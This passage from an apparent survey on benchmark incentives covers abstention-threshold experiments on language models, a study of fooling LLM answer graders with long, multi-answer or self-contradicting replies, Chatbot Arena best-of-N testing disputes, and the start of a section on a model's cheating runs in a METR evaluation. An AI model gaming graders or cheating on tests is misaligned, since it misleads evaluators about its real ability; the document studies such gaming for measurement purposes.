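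The exclusion of new versions matters most for tests of language models, which can write new text for every request. The proof assumes a finite list of versions that the auditor has already sorted into classes, so the grader would have to decide whether each new output means the same as a known harmful one. A program that could do this reliably would already detect known kinds of harm well, leaving the repair much less to correct.

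## Experiments: do models move their answers between categories when the scoring changes?

Under a threshold of $t$, a system maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above $t$. Experimenters can test whether language models do this by stating the scoring rule in the prompt, changing the rule, and counting how many answers turn into abstentions.

A change in how often a model abstains can have different causes. The model is responding to the wording if it abstains more under one of two prompts that describe the same payoffs differently, and to the incentive if the prompts differ only in their payoffs. To say that a model is deliberately gaming the score is a stronger claim, because it means the model changes an output's category to gain points without doing the task any better. Abstaining more when errors lose more points is not gaming, since the penalty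 is meant to encourage abstention.

### Four frontier models

For the case study in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each question alone and then with a stated threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. At 0, they told the model never to abstain. The table shows points per 100 questions.

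| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, instructed to guess | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

The rule made the most difference where it went against a model's usual behavior. The scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when the prompt stated no rule, and it gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess. Grok 4 declined only about 4%, and it gained 20 points when told that errors carried a penalty.

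A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, changed even more. It declined most of the questions by default but only 1.5% when instructed never to abstain. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of errors by 55.9, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. This still put it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini had been more accurate when the prompt stated no rule.

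These comparisons change the wording and the incentive together. Comparing the thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 is cleaner because only the numbers in the rule change. The four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds in all cases but one, but they still abstained too little. All four had negative scores at 0.75 and 0.9, while a model that declined every question would have scored 0. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of questions right when guessing, so it could have scored 0 at this threshold by keeping those correct answers and declining about a fifth of the questions it got wrong.

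Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the two answers disagree. With no scoring rule stated, this lowered accuracy for every model (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score. At a threshold of 0, the model instead picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the accuracy gain there shows the value of a second attempt and is little evidence about abstention.

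### Offering an abstention and raising the threshold

A prompt that mentions abstaining might make a model abstain more, whatever threshold the prompt states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the mention of abstaining and the stated threshold independently to separate their effects. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three training stages of four open recipes for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, both sets of short factual questions.

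Moon used the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues word for word. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions on which models abstained. The last two rows are from a further group of eight larger or different open models.

| Model | No rule | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, $t$ = 0.5 | Line, $t$ = 0.9 |
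|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3, final | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3, final | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

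Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Phi-4's abstention had plenty of room and changed by less than 3 points, and in three other models with abstention between 38% and 66%, it changed by at most 3.4 points.

Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, stating the rule as point penalties produced 24% abstention, and two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. A line that allowed "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced 55%. A request to keep the reply short lowered abstention to 9%, so a restriction on length does not explain the effect of the "I abstain" line. That line both names the abstention and limits the form of the reply, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

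The models were about as careful with a 50% threshold as with a 75% threshold. An evaluator who compared only the 20% and the 91% could easily miss this and conclude that the second prompt had made the models careful about the 75% threshold in particular.

### A consistency check on each question

Average abstention can hide what happens to individual questions, so Moon compared each model's decisions on the same question at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% should answer at the first two thresholds and decline at the other three. A model with a different estimate should switch at a different point, but no fixed estimate can justify declining at 0.5 and answering at 0.9. Only six of the 32 possible patterns of answering and declining are consistent with a fixed estimate.

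The check doesn't require knowing the model's estimate. Without the "I abstain" line, the share of questions that failed it ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across the 12 checkpoints, averaging 13.5%. Moon does not call this a rate of disobedience, because the stated threshold could itself change a model's estimate, and small random differences between decisions would add some reversals.

With the "I abstain" line, no checkpoint failed on more than 7.6% of its questions, but passing proves little because a model that answers everything or declines everything passes on every question. At a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, which would be correct if its confidence was below 50% on each of them. When Moon made it answer those 483 questions, it got 32% right. Declining was therefore reasonable on average, but the model could not distinguish the questions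 it would get right from the rest.

The failure rates also depend on the grader. Moon's main grader, a language model, sometimes counted a reply as an abstention when the tested model hadn't declared one. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention under the plain rule was of this kind. A simple program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence found failures on 32% to 54% of questions for the OLMo 3 checkpoints, but on at most 2.3% for the rest. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with checked human labels 97.1% of the time and the program 83.8%, so the language model's failure rates are more credible. Still, much of the apparent movement between categories in three of the recipes came from vague replies rather than decisions to abstain.

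### When the model knows its chance of being right

A model could ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. On 50 questions, the prompt gave the model its earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 0.8, for example, the model should give the answer under a threshold of 0.5 and abstain under 0.9.

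On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that shifted in the right places but gradually could score only about 0.22. The models scored 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of giving the real question and answer. The responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on the models' own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test does not isolate their use of the threshold.

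Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which were outside the main group, did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model can evidently compare two numbers in a prompt without applying the same comparison to its own knowledge.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can decide which answers to keep instead of leaving that decision to the model. In Moon's version, the model first answers every question. A separate prompt then asks whether the answer is correct, and the probability the model assigns to "true" serves as a raw confidence score. Moon used questions with known answers to convert that score into an estimated chance of being right, and kept only the answers whose estimate exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase coverage, so this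 method passes the consistency check automatically.

The table compares it with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. A correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns $t$, so the gain is the model's average score per question minus the $t$ it would get by abstaining on every question.

| Threshold | Line: coverage | Line: accuracy when answering | Line: gain | External: coverage | External: accuracy when answering | External: gain |
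|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | +0.025 | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | +0.008 | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it let the models answer far more questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers picked by each method, the two sets were about equally accurate. At 0.75, the difference between the gains was too small to be sure of.

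These results used labelled answers from the test questions, though no question was scored using its own label. The method was less reliable on new data. With the conversion fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it kept 29% of the answers and did worse than declining every question. PopQA covers obscure subjects as well as famous ones, so a given raw score probably corresponded to a lower chance of being right there. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the conversion was too cautious, which did less harm. The method still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5 and showed no clear difference from it at 0.75.

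Moon's plan fixed the main hypotheses before any replies were graded, and Moon labelled the later analyses, including this one, as exploratory. The record of the plan rests mostly on Moon's own account. An outside timestamp confirms only that the plan existed before grading.

### Multiple choice without a correct option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions. The model could choose one of the remaining options or abstain. They told the model that a correct choice would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1 and abstaining would score 0. They kept 1,118 questions after excluding those where another option might also be right.

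The table shows how often each model chose an invalid option when the correct one was absent. It covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run with the correct option present, because a model that could not solve the original question might choose a wrong option out of ignorance. For the first three columns of results, the prompt told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. For the last column, the prompt omitted that instruction and mentioned only the penalty.

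| Model | Loses 0.5 | Loses 1 | Loses 2 | Loses 1, penalty mentioned alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |

Quadrupling the penalty had almost no effect, while the instruction about invalid options cut the errors substantially. GPT-4.1-mini did worse with a general instruction about uncertainty, at 48.2%, than with the penalty alone. In these models, as in Moon's, changing the wording of the prompt moved more answers between categories than changing the payoffs did.

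The result for penalties is weaker than it looks, because all three are small beside the 4 points for a correct choice. If a model gives an option a chance $q$ of being right and an error loses $L$ points, choosing it pays when

$$q > \frac{L}{4+L}$$

which is 11% for a penalty of 0.5, 20% for 1 and 33% for 2. A model that is 60% sure of an invalid option should choose it under all three. Kim and Jung show that models fail to notice that the right answer is missing, but their test would detect a response to the penalty only if models often had confidence between 11% and 33%.

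They tested three more models at the middle penalty only. GPT-5 chose an invalid option in 10.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4% and Qwen3-8B in 8.6%. The low figure for Qwen3-8B may be unreliable, because on average only 76.9% of its responses after the removal were complete and readable enough to count.

### Rewarding abstention during training

Researchers can also apply a scoring incentive during training, by reinforcing outputs that score well, instead of testing whether a finished model follows an incentive stated in a prompt. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both this kind of training and a separate answer selector on the open model Qwen3-14B. For a threshold $t$, a correct answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one lost $t$ and an abstention earned 0. They trained at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and tested at 0.65 and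 0.85 on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, another factual question set.

Their earlier experiments come closest to testing whether accuracy scoring teaches models to guess. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, and another with the same reward plus a penalty for errors. On new TriviaQA questions scored with a penalty for errors, the first version averaged −0.133 and the second +0.034. Two models with 1.7 billion parameters showed gaps in the same direction. The gaps probably arose because the accuracy reward gave the models nothing for abstaining, but the scores alone don't show how many answers changed category.

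In the newer experiments, the team tested whether the reward also needs to follow the threshold in the prompt. Some models trained with a penalty that matched the stated threshold, while others trained on the same prompts but always with the penalty for a threshold of 0.75. The matched version scored higher on average, but the direction of the difference varied across the three training runs, and its 99% interval included zero. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about 2 points in both versions, so matching the reward to the threshold cannot explain that small response.

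Terven and colleagues point out that the model may not learn from the incentive. Their training method samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the average of the others. If every sampled response is an answer, a correct one earns exactly 1 point more than a wrong one whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.9, so the threshold cancels out of the comparison. The model can learn from the threshold only when some of the samples are abstentions.

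The selector, a copy of the model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct, worked better. The system shows an answer only if the selector's estimate exceeds the threshold.

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Wrong among answers, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained with a matching penalty, all thresholds per question | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
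| Trained with a fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Declining everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector let through more answers than the simple confidence filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong, so its lower error rate did not come from answering less often. On NQ-Open, it still scored lower than declining every question would have. As in Moon's transfer test, a conversion from scores to probabilities that worked for one set of questions did not work for another.

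The grading is also a source of doubt because it required an exact match with a reference answer. In a reviewed sample of 150 responses, 40 that had been marked wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so it does not give an overall rate of grading errors. Correcting those 40 grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

Moon also trained abstention, using example replies instead of rewards, and found that it could be very brittle. After learning from examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 answered 31% of the questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when asked to keep its reply to a few words. A version trained on examples at four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but it also stopped being cautious when asked for a short reply. The model seems to have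 based its abstentions more on a particular form of prompt than on its chance of being wrong.

### Trying to sway the grader

None of these experiments tests for deliberate gaming, because each rule rewards the behaviour its designers want. Gaming becomes visible when a model can earn points without giving a better answer. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) sets up this situation for graders that use a language model to compare a free-text answer with a reference. It instructs models to write long answers, to offer several answers at once, or to give a correct answer and then contradict it.

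These tactics did not raise scores. Graders that had to choose between correct and incorrect were also more robust than graders that scored on a continuous scale. On a continuous scale, a list containing the right answer might get partial credit, whereas a grader with two categories has to decide whether the list as a whole counts as an answer.

The experiment tests how easily a grader can be fooled and does not show whether models would try these tactics without instructions. It also covers only a few simple tricks. A system trained on a grader's verdicts for thousands of steps could find others, so the result is reassuring only about crude manipulation. Records of agents cheating on tests are more useful evidence than abstention counts that systems exploit a scoring rule unprompted.

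### Small open models and frontier systems

Moon's 12 checkpoints are far smaller than the systems at the top of public leaderboards, and size may matter. In the test with supplied probabilities, the larger model followed the threshold better in each of three families. In the OLMo 2 family, the score rose from 0.01 at 7 billion parameters to 0.25 at 32 billion. Under the plain rule at 0.75, the larger OLMo 2 also scored better than it would have by declining every question, which none of the 12 checkpoints did. It answered more of the questions it knew, but it too barely changed how often it abstained when the threshold rose.

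Moon ran the final versions of the four small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the revised test, to compare them with the frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, both groups scored lower than they would have by declining every question. The frontier models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but none of the small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Overconfidence under a stated rule therefore also occurs in frontier models, but failure to adjust to the threshold may be limited to small ones.

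Unlike Moon, Kalai and colleagues did not test their thresholds both with and without an explicit abstention line, so even the frontier comparison leaves the effect of wording unclear. Kim and Jung varied the penalty only for smaller or cheaper commercial models, not for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Running Moon's design on current frontier models would show how much of their abstention depends on the stated number and how much on the invitation to abstain.

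## Leaderboard records: testing many versions and submitting the best

A developer can also raise a score without changing how any model answers by testing several versions and publishing only the best. The fullest records of this come from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models. A user types a request, reads outputs from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site uses these results to calculate a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers had been using the site.

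### From votes to a rating

Chatbot Arena rates models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from pairwise contests. Each model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the chance that it beats model $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

The site finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a more familiar scale:

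$$\text{Arena Score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, and one with a 17-point lead 52%.

Suppose model A has 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties against model B. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, A has 60 wins out of 100. Its odds are 60 to 40, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. If B has the same lead over model C, the method predicts that A will beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

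Such predictions assume that the votes are a fair sample of each model's contests, that strength carries over from one pairing to another, and that a chain of contests links all the models. Singh and colleagues simulated contests among four models as the requests gradually shifted from one type of task to another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of all four, because its rating still reflected the old tasks.

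Even if the assumptions hold, a rating based on a limited number of votes has some noise. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 7.8 points after 2,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### The best of N equal versions

Suppose a developer enters two copies of one model. Both have the same true score, and each measured score differs from it by random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the average gap is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the higher score exceeds the true one by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, on average.

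For $N$ copies, let $F(x)$ be the probability that one measured score falls below $x$. The best score falls below $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $F(x)^N$. Singh and colleagues use this to write the expected gain from publishing the best score instead of a single one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{single}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^N\right)dx$$

A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a higher power, so the gain is positive whenever the scores vary and the developer enters more than one copy. With normal noise, the integral is $\sigma$ times a constant that depends only on $N$.

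| Copies tested | Gain in standard deviations | Points at 2,000 votes each | Points at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

The first few copies bring most of the gain. At 3,000 votes each, the expected gain is about 10 points with ten copies and 14.3 with 50. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for 50 copies because it uses $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, an upper limit on the expected gain.

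### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. The public data left out tests of unreleased models, so the team also collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each unnamed model what model it was and who had trained it, and used the answers to attribute it to a developer.

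The researchers found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 private models, Amazon 7, OpenAI 3 and Nvidia 2, while xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had 1 each. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Cohere, where many of them worked, entered 6 as part of the study.

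Developers could run these tests in parallel and did not have to publish the results. Singh and colleagues argue that this let a few large companies pick their best score while others, unaware of the option, entered a single model.

Private tests also gave developers training data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every request users send to it. Running three private versions instead of one raised the share of requests that Cohere collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure the effect of such data, the team trained three copies of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples taken from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests drawn from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model, as judged by GPT-4o. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The gain did not extend to MMLU, though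 a model could become better at conversation in general without improving on multiple-choice questions.

### Luck and real differences

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the advantage from private testing. They drew the scores of $N$ versions from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each $N$ from 1 to 50. With ten versions, the highest score was about 100 points above the mean.

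The simulation used only true scores, with no votes, so it does not measure the effect of luck. Its result depends almost entirely on how much the versions differ. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points (100/1.54). Two versions picked at random would then differ by about 73 points on average, which is a lot for finalists from one development programme. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the top model on the site won 58% of its contests with the model in 20th place, which implies a gap of only 56 points.

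*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a smaller estimate in an appendix to a later revision, a gain of 50 points from testing 20 versions. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 points. The summary of results in the same revision still gives a gain of 100 points from testing ten versions.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores and $\sigma$ that of the measurement noise. If both are normally distributed, the best measured score exceeds the average version's true score by $e_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ on average, where $e_N$ is the multiple from the table above. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. The next table shows the split for ten versions with 3,000 votes each.

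| Spread of true scores ($\tau$) | Lead of the published score | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 9.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| 5 points | 12.4 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| 20 points | 32.3 | 29.3 | 3.0 |
| 65 points (original simulation) | 100.5 | 99.6 | 0.9 |

When the versions differ more, the total lead is bigger and the part due to luck is smaller, because the best version usually gets the highest rating. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead a bias that persists however many votes the site collects. But with a spread of 20 points, more than nine-tenths of the lead reflects a real preference among the site's users. If the developer releases that version, its rating is nearly right.

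The comparison with rivals can still be unfair. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger one because it chooses among several versions while its rival enters only one. The ranking of the two released models may be correct, but it doesn't reliably show which developer makes better models in general. The rival probably also had several candidates and had to choose among them without the site's votes.

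### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues tried both situations on the real site in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

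LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the study left out the margins of error, and gives the identical copies' scores as 1069 (plus or minus 27) and 1054 (plus 18 or minus 22). If these are 95% intervals, chance alone would separate the copies by about 14 points on average, so the observed gap is unremarkable.

That does not settle the complaint, because the copies were known to be identical, so the gap between them is noise, and a developer benefits from that noise by publishing the higher-scoring copy. With noise of this size, choosing the better of two copies adds about 7 points on average. If the scores of the two 32B versions were about as noisy, their 38-point gap was a little over twice its standard error and probably reflected a real difference as well as noise.

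### The version of Llama 4 that users could not get

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says users were confused because they did not find it better than some of the models ranked below it. A likely reason, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users.

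More votes correct a lucky score, but here they would only have given a more precise rating of a model the public did not have. Even an accurate rating could have misled anyone choosing a model. LMArena later wrote that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. The Maverick case suggests that the policy depended on developers entering the same version they released.

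The case also shows that a lead in user votes may not reflect the released model, since a developer can tune one version to please voters and release another with different strengths. The 27 private tests may have helped Meta find a version that voters liked, but the study does not show which tested version, if any, became the ranked model.

### The operators' reply

The operators first responded that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. They presented this as a way to stop developers from reporting their highest test score. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger who quotes their post, objected that this did not solve the problem. If a developer uses the test scores to choose which model to release, the published score is still the highest of several, and the others remain hidden.

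The operators replied more fully about the size of the effect in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It criticises the original simulation for using an arbitrary spread and for mixing real differences with noise. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. When the operators simulated identical entries using real data from the site, they found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

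This is close to the 14.3 points that the normal approximation gives, and well below 100. The operators are right about the size of the luck effect, but their claim that 11 points is negligible is open to question. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that people publicly discuss gaps of 5 to 20 points on this leaderboard. In March 2026, 56 points separated first place from 20th, so 11 points would have been worth about four places on average.

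The operators also point out that the gain shrinks as new users vote. How fast depends on whether the rating still counts the votes cast during testing. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies with 2,000 votes each and releases the best, whose score is 15.5 points too high on average. If the site pools the test votes with the new ones, the excess falls to about 7.8 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.6 after 18,000. If the site discarded the test votes at release, the excess would disappear at once, but the rating would be noisier in the first days.

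The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the operators as saying they tried to meet all requests within their capacity. Even if the rule was open to everyone, it could have favoured large companies, which have more versions to test and more staff to follow the site's policies.

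Some of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models because its own statistics gave 40.9%. The later version of the study attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, which have public parameters but more restrictive licences. The two shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

In their revised appendix, Singh and colleagues accept that the gain from testing identical copies disappears as votes accumulate, but maintain that the advantage persists when the versions differ, which they consider the realistic case. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* published by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still alleges selective disclosure but refers to Meta only as "one provider". Sara Hooker, the study's senior author and then head of research at Cohere, told the Canadian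 technology news site BetaKit that the leaderboard had shown a clear pattern of unreliable rankings.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cohere's newest model ranked 19th at the time, according to the Canadian business publication The Logic, and the operators were defending their own product. Their factual claims are still fairly easy to reconcile. A developer that tested dozens of equally good versions gained perhaps 10 to 15 points by luck. Choosing among versions that differed could add more, and most of that additional gain was real in the sense that voters preferred the chosen model.

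### Policy changes

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three. Even if the operators did not publish every score, a limit of three would reduce the gain from luck at 3,000 votes from 12.7 points with 27 copies to 5.4 points with three.

LMArena did not promise either. It said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and would mark which models it had retired. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

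The label would warn readers about the largest campaigns, but a developer can avoid it by staying under the cut-off. Testing ten identical copies with 2,000 votes each brings an average gain of 12 points without triggering the label. The promise also doesn't include discarding the votes from testing. If the site pools them with the new votes, about half of the original excess remains when the label comes off.

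The site, now called Arena, still had the reply online in August 2026, including its reference to a "future policy release". The unchanged post is no evidence of whether the operators later carried out the plan.

A change in how Chatbot Arena ranks models has made luck more important. The site used to account for margins of error by ranking a model according to how many others were clearly better, so two copies of the same model with overlapping margins could share a rank or come close to it. Hays and colleagues report that by March 2026 the site no longer allowed ties. Without ties, a one-point lead is enough to decide the order.

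### Copies entered in public

Publishing every score would not by itself remove the reward for multiple entries. Hays and colleagues study developers who openly enter copies of a model and care only about whether one of their models comes first, overall or in a class such as open-weight models. They compare two effects of entering an extra copy. It gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, and it adds a competitor, which slightly changes every other model's rating.

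They prove that, given enough votes, the extra chance outweighs the disturbance if the developer's model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. The proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, so the problem comes from limited data, not a faulty rating method. In simulations fitted to the site's data, some models rose substantially in rank after their developer entered one or a few copies.

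One remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires developers to rank their own models before the site publishes its ranking. If the votes contradict the developer's order, the site gives all the affected models the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of the same model and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, the votes match the developer's order and A keeps its 1069. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, both get 1052. The developer's best score is A's score in either case, so the second copy doesn't give the developer another chance at a lucky high score.

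When the models really differ and the developer ranks them correctly, the rule also makes the leaderboard more accurate. The guarantee is approximate because each copy still slightly affects the other ratings, though this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. The guarantee also doesn't cover private testing, in which a developer discards its losing versions before entering any in the public ranking.

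### Tests that leave no record

The count of 27 Meta models is a minimum. Singh and colleagues collected only 5,864 contests from the main leaderboard over the three months, so they could have missed models that appeared rarely. They also could not attribute another 14 private models to any developer. Some attributions rest on little evidence, since several of the Meta models identified themselves only once or twice. A model's account of its origin can also be wrong, since the operators' own test models identified themselves as coming from OpenAI or Google.

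The sampling period also coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was. A developer that released its main model in the autumn would have done most of its testing before the count began. Singh and colleagues suspect that such testing was already happening before then, because Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it with another version a day later. This is consistent with parallel testing, but Google could also have had a newer version ready that it had not tested on the site.

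The researchers had no access to the scores of other companies' private models, and without those scores nobody outside the site can calculate how much a particular released model gained from selection. The number of versions a company tested also does not establish its motive, because a company that tests 27 versions to learn what users like leaves the same public record as one that is looking for a lucky score. The two would differ in whether the company used the votes to choose a version, whether it expected the published score to be too high, and whether it released the version it had tested.

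An audit of the site would require a full log of entries and scores, which could establish how many versions a company tested there and which it chose. The log would not include comparisons that the company ran with its own paid voters. If the company chose a version by those votes, lucky results among them would not raise the public rating, because the site would test the chosen model with new votes. But the choice could still favour a version tuned to please voters.

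## Benchmark results re-scored: excluded tasks, faulty tests and cheating runs

A developer that tests 27 versions of a model has 27 sets of outputs to choose from. Even with a single set of outputs, changing the scoring rule can greatly change the result. In a June 2026 evaluation, the same runs of one model gave estimates of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators classified the runs in which it cheated.

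### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The evaluators were from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than the expert.

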